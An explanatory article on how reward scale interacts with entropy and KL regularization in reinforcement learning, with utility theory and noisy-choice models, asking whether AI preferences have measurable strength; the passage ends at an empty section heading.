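# Entropy and KL regularization, reward scale and the strength of preferences

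## Why does multiplying every reward by ten usually change nothing?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring what it does. The scores are called rewards, and the reward scale is the factor that multiplies all of them. An agent that simply maximizes reward behaves the same at every positive scale, so the size of its rewards seems to carry no information about how strongly it prefers one thing to another. Two common changes to what an agent maximizes are entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, and KL (Kullback-Leibler) regularization, which adds a penalty for departing from a fixed earlier version of the agent. Under either one, multiplying the rewards changes the agent's behavior. Whether this gives preferences a measurable strength is an open question for people who think an AI system's preferences could matter morally.

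### Rewards, returns and the best policy

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out the usual formal model. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, the environment moves it to a new state (possibly by chance), and the reward function attaches a number to that move. A policy is the rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

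G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. Because chance affects both the environment and the policy, the return varies from run to run, so we rank policies by their expected return, the average over runs, written J(π) for a policy π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that choosing a policy this way is an instance of maximizing expected utility, the standard rule for rational choice under uncertainty.

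Now multiply every reward by a positive constant c and write J′ for the new expected return. The proof that the best policy stays the best takes two lines:

J′(π) = E[c·r₀ + γ·c·r₁ + γ²·c·r₂ + …] = c·J(π)

If J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every policy π, then c·J(π*) ≥ c·J(π) for every policy π.

In a single choice between lever A, which gives a reward of 1, and lever B, which gives 0, a policy that pulls A with probability p has an expected return of p, which is highest at p = 1. If the rewards are 10 and 0 instead, the expected return is 10p, which is also highest at p = 1. The advantage of always pulling A over tossing a coin grows from 0.5 to 5, but its size doesn't affect a pure maximizer's choice, which would be A even if the advantage were 0.0005.

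Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change which policy is best for a reward-maximizing agent. The constant has to be positive because multiplying by −1 turns the worst policy into the best one. It has to apply to every reward because changing their relative sizes can change what the agent does. If an agent has time either to deliver a parcel for 3 points or to tidy a shelf for 1, it delivers the parcel, and it still does so if both rewards are multiplied by ten. If only the reward for tidying is multiplied by ten, tidying is worth 10 points against 3, and the agent tidies the shelf instead.

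Adding a constant to every reward is riskier than multiplying every reward by a positive constant, because it can change the best policy when the agent can end its own task. In the setting of *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015), the agent goes on forever and discounts the future, so adding d to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same d/(1−γ) and leaves the best policy unchanged. But suppose an agent gets 10 for leaving a maze, which ends the task, and 0 for each step it wanders inside. The best policy is to leave. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, with γ = 0.9, leaving at once gives 12 but wandering forever gives 2/(1−0.9) = 20, so the best policy is now to stay.

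All of this concerns the best policy, not how a program finds it. A learning algorithm tuned for small rewards may work poorly when they grow, though Daswani and Leike expect a sensible algorithm to adapt without much trouble.

An observer of a perfect maximizer learns less about its rewards than the scaling result suggests. If lever B gave a reward of 0.99 instead of 0, the agent would still pull A every time, so its behavior shows only that A's reward is higher than B's. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to the rewards leave the optimal policies of a given environment unchanged, and rescaling is only a small part of that set.

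### The same freedom in utility theory

Economists and philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone trained an agent. A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes. If the numbers only have to rank the outcomes correctly, the utility is ordinal, and any numbers that give the same ranking will do. To derive more than a ranking from preferences, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered choices between lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities.

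The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Someone offers you a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjusts p until you do not mind which you get. If that happens at p = 3/4, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so you could just as well give Amsterdam utility 1 and Cardiff utility 5, and Bangkok would then have utility 4.

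Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this is all the freedom there is. Their theorem puts four conditions on preferences over lotteries. You can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and your comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). For any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good to you (continuity). And mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries does not reverse your preference between them (independence). If your preferences meet the conditions, some utility function u represents you as maximizing expected utility, and any other function that does so has the form

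u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

This is a positive affine transformation. In the holiday example, a is 4 and b is 1. The difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff on both scales (0.75 against 0.25, then 3 against 1), so ratios of differences are meaningful within one person's preferences. The size of any single difference is arbitrary, because a can be any positive number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same answers fit a person for whom the three holidays run from living hell to a dream come true and one for whom they run from bad to quite bad.

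The same freedom applies to rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that ranks lotteries over whole sequences of events by their expected return, and ask what one could learn about its rewards from the complete ranking. The ranking does not determine their overall scale. It also stays the same under changes to rewards the agent can never reach, and under potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another and shifts every total return by the same amount. So even unlimited data on how the agent would gamble cannot distinguish rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 10 and 0.

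Some economists would not grant even the ratios. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, reconstruct the doctrine of ordinalism, on which a preference is merely a disposition to rank options. An ordinalist treats the sentence "she prefers hot chocolate to coffee more than she prefers tea to herbal tea" as undefined, since it does something other than rank drinks. Against this stands an argument from even-chance lotteries. Preferring an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x is equivalent, by simple rearrangement, to

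u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z),

and many took such comparisons of utility to measure how much more a person prefers w to x than y to z. In the holiday case you would take Bangkok for certain over an even chance of the other two, which matches Bangkok's being further from Amsterdam than from Cardiff. The ordinalist can answer that you have ranked two gambles and done nothing else. Baccelli and Mongin add that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is cardinal only relative to the expected-utility format: the exponential of expected utility orders the same lotteries equally well. Whoever is right, the argument is about ratios. Neither side gets an absolute size out of choices between lotteries.

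### Why scale matters if nobody can consult a feeling

A person can report that one wish is overwhelming and another mild, and listeners know roughly what that is like. Several philosophers hold that an AI system might have morally important preferences without any feelings behind them, in which case we couldn't judge how strong those preferences are by how they feel.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that most theories of desire do not require consciousness, and that many of them count language agents (programs that use a language model to plan, and store goals as text) as having desires. It then applies desire satisfactionism, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what they want. One advantage it claims for this theory is that weighing how much each good contributes to a life is straightforward, whereas it is difficult for a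 theory with a list of objective goods. The obvious way to weigh them is by the strength of each desire, which assumes that desires in a system without feelings have strengths we can find.

Others share this view. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Ladak's 2024 conclusion that AI systems with complex enough preferences and goals may have moral standing whether or not they are conscious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts on whether a computer could have welfare without subjective experience, and listed desires and preferences among the possible grounds. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports disagreement about whether satisfying desires matters in beings that are not conscious.

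Some philosophers on the other side of that split would reject the argument at an earlier step. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something to be the case is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system that cannot feel pleasure wants nothing. Heathwood, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, distinguishes genuine attraction to a thing from a mere disposition to pursue it, and holds that only attraction bears on well-being. If he is right, the strength of a program's disposition to act could have no moral weight, however precisely we measure it.

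Even if preferences do count, measuring their strength by the size of the reward has strange consequences, which a post in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Artificial suffering and Pascal's mugging* describes. If a bigger stored reward means more welfare, then welfare grows exponentially with computing power, because more memory means more digits, and training agents on enormous rewards becomes the most valuable thing an altruist can do. A commenter points out that in Python one could simply set the reward to infinity. The commenter thinks the absolute scale of the rewards doesn't matter if it doesn't affect how the agent functions, and that someone unsure about this should still not let the other view win merely because its stakes are higher.

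Daswani and Leike reached a similar position formally. They wanted a definition of happiness for learning agents that didn't depend on the scale of the rewards, and they set aside whether the agents consciously experience anything. They proposed defining happiness as how well things turn out minus how well the agent expected them to. An agent that expects 0.4 from its last step and receives 1 scores 0.6. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises the score to 6 once the agent's expectations adjust. As they acknowledge, the definition only partly meets their requirement, because rescaling preserves whether the score is positive or negative but changes its exact value, which therefore can't be used to compare two agents.

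### When scale does show in behavior

The commenter's view depends on scale making no difference to how the agent functions, but for many agents it does. To describe how much, we need a few measures of randomness. We will illustrate each with a policy that pulls lever A 90% of the time and lever B 10% of the time.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula is −Σ p ln p, summed over the options, which gives 0.33 for the 90/10 policy. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 and a certain choice has 0. These values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

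The log-odds of A over B are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, here ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q. The divergence of the 90/10 policy from a coin toss is 0.37 nats. The order matters, since the divergence of the coin toss from the 90/10 policy is 0.51 nats.

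The temperature α is the weight on an entropy bonus, or the noise level in a choice rule where the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their rewards divided by α. If A's reward is higher by 1 and α is 0.5, the log-odds are 2 and the agent pulls A about 88% of the time.

In the two-lever example with the temperature at 1, rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B produce log-odds of 1, so the agent pulls A 73% of the time. Rewards of 10 and 0 produce log-odds of 10, and the agent pulls B about once in 22,000 tries. Multiplying the rewards by ten made no difference to a pure maximizer, but it changes how often this agent pulls each lever. KL regularization has a similar effect, with the reward difference divided by the KL coefficient β instead of the temperature. β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from a reference model, which is usually the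 same model before reinforcement learning.

But if the temperature is also raised to 10, the agent goes back to pulling A 73% of the time. Only the ratio of reward to temperature affects what the agent does, and in an artificial agent a developer may have chosen both numbers. An agent that almost never pulls B might want A very much, or it might want A mildly and have very little noise in its choices. These might also be two descriptions of the same fact. It is therefore unclear whether someone who measures the ratio has measured the strength of a preference or only how two settings compare.

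## How does an entropy bonus make the size of rewards matter?

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards an agent for acting unpredictably as well as for doing its task. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the agent maximizes

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α·H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, H is the entropy of the policy's distribution over actions in that state, and α is the temperature. One nat of entropy is worth α units of reward. As α shrinks toward zero, the objective approaches ordinary expected return. Developers add the bonus mainly because an agent that keeps varying its actions explores more and is less likely to settle early on a mediocre policy.

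### A single choice

Take the two levers again, with one pull. Suppose the agent moves a tiny amount of probability ε from lever A to lever B. Its expected reward falls by ε(r_A − r_B). Its entropy rises by ε·ln(p_A/p_B), which is worth α times as much in reward. The agent gains from such shifts until the two amounts are equal, so the best policy satisfies

ln(p_A/p_B) = (r_A − r_B)/α

This is the log-odds rule given earlier, now derived from the entropy bonus. The same argument explains why the agent never becomes certain. As p_B approaches zero, ln(p_A/p_B) grows without limit, so giving B a small enough probability always adds more in entropy bonus than it loses in reward, however bad B is.

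With more than two options the condition holds for every pair, which gives the rule known as the softmax or Boltzmann policy:

π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r(b)/α) over all options b

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) derives it through the KL divergence. For any policy p, expected reward plus α times entropy comes to

α·ln Z − α·KL(p‖π)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals π. So the softmax policy is the unique best one, and α·ln Z is the highest score any policy can reach.

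Here is how four policies score when α is 1.

| Policy | Score with rewards 1 and 0 | Score with rewards 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1.193 | 5.693 |
| A 73% of the time | 1.313 | 7.893 |
| A 99.995% of the time | 1.0005 | 10.00005 |
| Always A | 1 | 10 |

With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, pulling B 27% of the time lowers the expected reward by 0.27 and adds 0.58 in entropy. With rewards of 10 and 0, pulling B that often lowers the expected reward by 2.7 and still adds only 0.58 in entropy, so the best policy almost never pulls B.

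If α also rises to 10, 73% is best again, because c·r + c·α·H equals c·(r + α·H). Every score in the first column goes up tenfold, so their order stays the same. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) uses this to drop α from its formulas, since dividing the rewards by α has the same effect.

### Choices that lead to further choices

A larger reward scale can change which option the agent favors in a sequence of choices, but in a single choice it only makes the agent pick its favorite more reliably.

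To see why, we need the value of a state to an agent that will go on collecting entropy bonuses. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) computes it by applying two equations repeatedly until the numbers settle:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α·ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Q is the soft value of taking action a in state s, V is the soft value of being in a state, and s′ is the next state. V is α·ln Z, as in the single choice, but with Q in place of the immediate reward. The policy is again a softmax, so the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q values divided by α. As *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) points out, Q counts reward from the present step but entropy only from the next step. The entropy of the present choice is included when the agent sets its policy.

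If a state offers n actions that are each worth q, its soft value is q + α·ln n. The second term is the entropy bonus for choosing uniformly among the n actions.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Action B gives no reward and leads to a state with four actions, each of which also gives no reward and ends the task. Without discounting, an ordinary reward maximizer takes A. For the maximum-entropy agent, B has a value of α·ln 4, which is 1.39 when α is 1 and so exceeds the value of A. The agent takes A with probability e/(e + 4), or about 40%. If the rewards are ten times larger and α stays at 1, the value of A rises to 10 while B stays at 1.39, and the agent takes A 99.98% of the time. A becomes the more likely choice once the rewards exceed 1.39 times their original size.

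This task has five possible routes. Route A has a return of 1, and the four routes through B each have a return of 0. If the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, the agent follows each route with probability proportional to exp(return/α). Each route through B is therefore less likely than A, but the four together can be more likely.

B's rewards are lower than A's by 1, but an observer who applied the single-choice formula to the first step would get log-odds of −0.39 for A over B and conclude that the agent values B's rewards more.

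### What happened when researchers varied the scale

Soft actor-critic is an algorithm that trains neural networks to maximize this objective, mostly for controlling robots. In the first of two 2018 papers on it, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with its rewards multiplied by different constants. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to use the rewards. With large rewards, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions. With an intermediate scale, the robot learned faster and performed better in the end. They found that the reward scale was the only setting they had to tune in practice, and that its best value differed from task to task.

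The formula predicts the failure at small scales but not the one at large scales. When rewards are large, the ideal maximum-entropy policy is close to the policy that maximizes reward alone, which would have walked well. The robot did badly because it stopped exploring before it found that policy. So changing the reward scale in this experiment changed both the agent's objective and how well it learned.

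In the same paper, the trained robots generally earned higher returns when they always took their policy's average action instead of sampling from the policy. A robot run this way has no randomness in its choices to measure, although the reward scale still influenced which average action it learned.

The second paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), states that the scale of the rewards matters under the maximum-entropy objective, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning. The temperature has to compensate for that scale, and a badly chosen temperature can drastically degrade performance, so the paper tunes it automatically.

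*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* later proved that a maximum-entropy policy and its temperature together determine the rewards, except for potential shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. Multiplying every reward by ten is neither kind of change, so the scale is no longer arbitrary. Someone who doesn't know the temperature, though, can recover only the ratio of rewards to temperature.

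Ranking reversals can make an agent learn the worse choice. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) give an example in which an agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions lead to a reward of 1 and the rest lead to −20. In the bad state, every action leads to −1. An agent that maximizes only reward goes to the good state and picks one of the actions that lead to 1. But at a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the soft value is −0.603 for heading to the good state and −0.304 for heading to the bad one, because in the bad state the agent can act completely randomly without lowering its reward. Soft actor-critic learned to go to the bad state, while PPO, a standard algorithm that they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good one.

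The margin in this example is small enough that raising all the rewards by a fifth would put the good state ahead again, at about −0.40 against −0.50. But Zhang and his coauthors show that the trap can be rebuilt at any temperature by multiplying the rewards by that temperature. More generally, they prove that for any task with continuous actions, one can add states that make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task without changing the ordinary best policy.

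Zhang and colleagues then compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six control problems. Soft actor-critic did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, where only a narrow range of actions works at critical moments. It did better on the other three, including a hopping robot that the entropy bonus pushed into a risky forward lean from which it learned to move well. To check that entropy caused the failures, they trained a second set of values without it and had the agent use those wherever the two sets differed greatly. This mostly fixed the failures on the vehicle and the quadrotor, which is good evidence that the reversal happens outside invented examples, although whether it hurts performance depends on the task.

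### The bonus grows with the number of actions

The four-action example works because a state with more actions gives a larger bonus. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) argues that this makes the strength of the bonus inconsistent across states. In one example, every route gives the same reward, but one action leads straight to the end and the other leads to a state with n further actions. The agent takes the direct action with probability 1/(n + 1) at any temperature.

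Loops make the problem worse. Suppose an agent can leave a room or take any of four actions that return it to the same room, and every action gives a reward of −1. At a temperature of 1 without discounting, each trip round the loop loses 1 in reward but can add up to 1.39 in entropy from the four returning actions, so staying forever has infinite soft value and the equations have no solution. If every action gives a reward of −10 instead, the agent leaves immediately 99.98% of the time.

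*Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* tests this on a grid with an adjustable number of dimensions. The agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the far corner, and at each step it can move up or down along any one dimension. With the temperature at 0.4, the time to reach the corner became very large beyond six dimensions. Six dimensions give 12 actions, so acting completely at random earns an entropy bonus of 0.4·ln 12 = 0.99 per step, just under the penalty of 1. Seven dimensions give 14 actions and a bonus of 1.06, which exceeds the penalty, so the agent gains more by wandering than by reaching the corner.

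The proposed fix is to divide the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there, so that choosing completely at random earns the same bonus in every state. This kept the agent close to the shortest path on the grid. In the earlier example, at an α of 1, the agent would take A half the time whether B led to four actions or four thousand. But the fix makes preferences harder to infer from choices, because the same reward difference produces different log-odds in states with different numbers of actions. A difference of 1 gives log-odds of 0.69 with two actions and 1.39 with four.

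Counting actions is also somewhat arbitrary. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that several actions can have the same effect. Entropy over actions then rewards the agent for choosing randomly among duplicates. If we replace lever B with four identical copies, the agent's chance of pulling A falls from 73% to 40%, even though the possible outcomes are the same. Baram et al. propose rewarding entropy over the next state instead.

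When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, entropy depends even on the choice of units. The entropy of a uniform choice over an interval is the logarithm of its width, so it is 0.69 nats for a control that runs from −1 to 1. If we change the units so that the same control runs from −10 to 10, the entropy becomes 3.0 nats, and with a range of −0.005 to 0.005 it becomes −4.6 nats.

Language models are an extreme case because they have so many possible answers. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and *TRE* (2026) compares their vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens with the roughly 10 actions in an Atari game. A thousand tokens chosen uniformly at random have an entropy of about 11,900 nats. Suppose exactly one thousand-token answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Even with α at 0.0001, random text earns an entropy bonus of 1.19, which is more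 than the reward for the right answer, so the ideal maximum-entropy policy would almost never give that answer. If we doubled the reward, the policy would almost always give it. Real training starts from a model that already favors sensible text and stops far short of this ideal, but the example shows that reward scale can matter a great deal when there are this many possible answers.

A theorem in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) also supports this. It puts an upper limit on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. The part of that limit due to the entropy bonus grows with the response length times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and is smaller when many responses are equally good. In a simulated task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when fewer than five were.

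Experiments on actual models have had mixed results. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a plain entropy bonus made a model choose its first token almost uniformly, with meaningless tokens ranked near the top, and *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) also reports collapse into a uniform policy. In *TRE*'s experiments, a weight of 0.0001 helped at a horizon of 32 steps but not at 512. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that developers have had strong results both with and without entropy bonuses. Shen got better results by computing the entropy over only the most likely tokens, which again changes what the agent is rewarded for at a given α.

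### The bonus grows with the length of the task

An agent collects the entropy bonus at every step until its task ends, so the bonus can lead it to delay finishing. In the maze example, adding 2 to the reward for every step caused the same problem by making it better to wander than to leave.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call the effect reward inflation and demonstrate it on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at one end, loses 0.05 per step, and finishes when it reaches the other end. With the temperature α fixed at 0.2, acting at random earns a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 for each step it doesn't finish. If the penalty were ten times larger, the agent would lose 0.36 per step by acting at random, and it would do better to finish. In their experiment, soft actor-critic made hardly any progress with α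 fixed at 0.2. When they let the temperature adjust during training, the agent eventually learned to finish, but more slowly.

The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged robot. Partway through training, it began doing the splits and staying there until time ran out, which let it keep collecting entropy bonuses without risking a fall that would end the episode. The entropy term can also encourage an agent to finish too early. If the range of a continuous action is narrow enough to make its entropy negative, each step carries a penalty, which the agent can avoid by ending the episode sooner.

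Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts the average bonus, so that a typical step adds no net bonus. The other removes entropy from the estimates of future value but still encourages randomness in the current choice. The second generally matched or beat standard soft actor-critic across a large set of control tasks. In theory, reward inflation disappears when a task never ends, because every policy then collects bonuses for the same number of steps. All three algorithms did solve an endless version of the chain, but the standard one was clearly worse on two robot-arm tasks that also had no end. Yu and colleagues suggest that a bonus that keeps changing during training makes values harder to learn and can also distract the agent from its task.

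### Is α a neutral yardstick?

For a single choice among fixed options, a reward difference of 3α always gives log-odds of 3, so α works as a unit for measuring preferences. It stops working once there are later choices, because the log-odds then also include the entropy bonus for future randomness, which depends on how many actions there are, how we describe them and how long the task lasts. This bonus can be sizeable. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) puts the gap between the regularized objective and the plain average reward on the order of α times the logarithm of the number of actions.

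An agent can also choose noisily without valuing having more options. Economists use the same softmax rule to model people's decisions over time. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that the standard version has a built-in preference for flexibility: adding an item to a future menu always makes that menu more attractive. The paper generalizes the model with a parameter for how the agent regards larger menus, and some settings make the agent averse to them. An earlier paper, *Recursive Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2012), describes two rules that match the softmax in one-off choices but treat future menus differently. One penalizes adding undesirable options.

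Suppose that, in the example with A and B, we replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty whose reference model is the uniform distribution. The agent then loses α for each nat of divergence from uniform. With n actions, this divergence is ln n minus the entropy, so when a single choice ends the task, the two objectives differ by a constant and produce the same policy. But a state with four equally good actions is now worth 0 instead of α·ln 4, because choosing at random there avoids the penalty without earning a bonus. With the same rewards and a temperature of 1, this agent takes A 73% of the time, while the agent with the entropy bonus takes it 40% of the time.

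An observer can avoid the problem by comparing two actions that lead to the same next state. Both actions then have the same expected future value, which cancels, so the log-odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference in their immediate rewards divided by α.

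## Can noisy choices show how strong a preference is?

A developer who trains an agent with an entropy bonus sets α, and can use it to recover reward differences from the agent's log-odds. Nobody sets a temperature like α for people, but they also choose inconsistently. Someone offered the same two lunches on ten days may take the soup seven times and the salad three times. Economists and psychologists have modeled such choices since the 1920s, mostly to find out what people prefer, but some also hoped the same data would show how strongly they prefer it.

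### From noisy utility to the logit model

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive value v, and that a person chooses x over y with probability v(x)/(v(x) + v(y)). If soup has a value of 3 and salad has a value of 1, she takes the soup 75% of the time. (Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had already used this formula for paired comparisons, and developers now train reward models with it.) Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, describe how the economist Daniel McFadden connected the formula to utility. In a random-utility model, each option has a fixed utility u plus some random noise ε, which takes a new value at every choice, and the person picks the option with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale σ, then

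P(x over y) = exp(u(x)/σ) / (exp(u(x)/σ) + exp(u(y)/σ))

This is the logit choice model. Luce's v is exp(u/σ), and the log-odds of choosing x over y are (u(x) − u(y))/σ. This is the same rule that the entropy bonus produced, with σ in place of α.

Gumbel noise gives this result because picking the highest total is then the same as picking the shortest of several random waiting times. If ε is Gumbel noise with scale σ, exp(−ε/σ) is an exponentially distributed waiting time with rate 1. Adding u(x) to ε changes the rate to exp(u(x)/σ). The probability that x has the shortest time is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the formula above.

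Now multiply all the utilities and all the noise by the same positive number λ:

Pr(λu(x) + λεₓ > λu(y) + λε_y) = Pr(u(x) + εₓ > u(y) + ε_y)

Dividing both sides of the inequality by λ cancels λ, so every choice probability stays the same. Likewise, the choice probabilities for the two levers didn't change when the rewards and the temperature both rose tenfold. More data can't distinguish the original numbers from those multiplied by λ, because both predict the same choices. Choices determine only utility differences divided by σ.

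Researchers get round this with a convention. Li and Xu set σ to 1 in several of their examples. One can also set the worst option's utility to 0 and the best option's to 1 and then estimate σ, but the estimate only measures the noise relative to the gap between those two options.

Even the ratio is hard to measure when the noise is small. If someone takes the soup on all 20 occasions, the ratio that best fits her choices is infinite. Statisticians can get a finite estimate by adding a prior or an upper limit, but Li and Xu point out that the size of the estimate then depends mainly on that prior or limit.

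Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, discusses a practical consequence of the missing scale, which economists call the scale factor problem. Transport researchers often combine records of real trips with answers to hypothetical questions, and the hypothetical answers contain less noise. If the researchers set σ to 1 in both datasets, the same tastes look stronger in the hypothetical one. Ratios of utilities don't have this problem. Suppose each extra minute of travel lowers a commuter's estimated utility by 0.1 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.5, so that a minute is worth 20 cents to her. If the noise were twice as large, the estimates would fall to 0.05 and 0.25, but a minute would still be worth 20 cents. Noisy choices can therefore show how much she cares about time relative to money, but not how much she cares about either.

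It also matters whether the noise comes from one person choosing inconsistently or from differences between people. Batley explains that the economists Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block designed the random-utility model for one person who faces the same choice repeatedly. McFadden applied it to many people who each choose once, which suited the data economists had. The mathematics is the same in both cases. But if 73% of commuters take the train, every commuter may be completely decided, and the percentage then reflects how much their tastes differ.

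Even one person's choice frequencies can be explained without the sizes of her utilities. In an example from Batley, someone chooses among three options on five occasions. Two of the options have utilities of 2 and 3 every time, while the third has a utility of 4 on two occasions and 1 on the other three. She picks the third option twice and the option with utility 3 three times. Squaring all the utilities leaves every choice unchanged, so a ranking that varies between occasions is enough to explain why she chooses one option 60% of the time. The sizes matter once we assume that the noise has the same distribution whatever the utilities are, as the logit model does.

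### Debreu's theorem

The logit model also assumes a particular shape for the noise. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that choice probabilities can yield a cardinal utility without that assumption. Write p(a, b) for the probability that a person chooses a over b. Debreu's main requirement, the quadruple condition, is that for any four options

if p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d), then p(a, c) ≥ p(b, d).

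He also required the options to have no gaps. If a person picks one option over a 60% of the time and another option over a 80% of the time, then for every percentage in between there must be something she picks over a that often. When both requirements hold, there is a utility function u such that

p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d),

and the only other functions that do this are positive affine transformations of u. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, then, only ratios of differences are meaningful.

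Suppose someone picks coffee over tea 73% of the time and juice over water 62% of the time. The quadruple condition then requires her to pick coffee over juice at least as often as tea over water. Frequencies of 88% and 82% would satisfy it, and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 for coffee, tea, juice and water would fit all four frequencies. If she instead picked coffee over juice 80% of the time and tea over water 85% of the time, no utilities could fit. The 73% and 62% would require coffee's utility lead over tea to be larger than juice's lead over water, which means coffee's lead over juice must be larger than tea's lead over water. The 80% and 85% would require coffee's lead over juice to be smaller than tea's lead over water.

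If someone chooses coffee over tea more consistently than she chooses juice over water, she may also prefer coffee to tea more strongly. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, whose work Baccelli and Mongin examine, counted choice probabilities among several ways of comparing utility differences. *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference* (Cavagnaro and Regenwetter, 2023) starts from the premise that the more strongly people prefer an option, the more likely they are to choose it. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites two studies that support this premise. In a 1937 study of favorite colors, people chose more consistently between colors that they had rated further apart. A 1951 study of gambling estimated people's utilities from bets they took about half the time. On the other bets, people chose the better option more often when the estimated difference in utility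 was larger.

With only a few options, though, we can infer little about the sizes of the utility differences from the order of the choice probabilities. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter illustrate this with a risk-seeking and a risk-averse buyer who choose among three prizes: a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40, and $25 for certain. Both buyers like the certain $25 best and the chance of $100 least, and both have a larger utility difference between the two gambles than between the $25 and the chance of $40. The order of the choice probabilities is therefore the same for both. But the difference between the two gambles is nine times the other difference for the risk-seeking buyer (17.1 against 1.9), and almost equal to it for the risk-averse buyer (1.9 against 1.8).

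An observer could estimate the buyer's attitude to risk precisely by fitting a probit model, which is like the logit but with normally distributed noise. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter warn that the estimate would be only as good as the assumption about the noise's shape. Debreu's requirement of no gaps solves the problem differently, because with enough prizes in between, the observer could count how many steps, each the size of the smaller difference, fit into the larger one.

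Even then, the ratios depend on expressing strength as a difference. Baccelli and Mongin show that if we replace u with its exponential, comparisons of differences become comparisons of ratios, and the new numbers fit the same data. Luce's values are an example. If three lunches have Luce values of 9, 3 and 1, their logit utilities with σ at 1 are 2.2, 1.1 and 0. Both sets of numbers predict the same choices, but the two steps between neighboring lunches are equal in utility, while in Luce's values the upper step is three times as large as the lower one (6 against 2).

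### The bicycle with a bell

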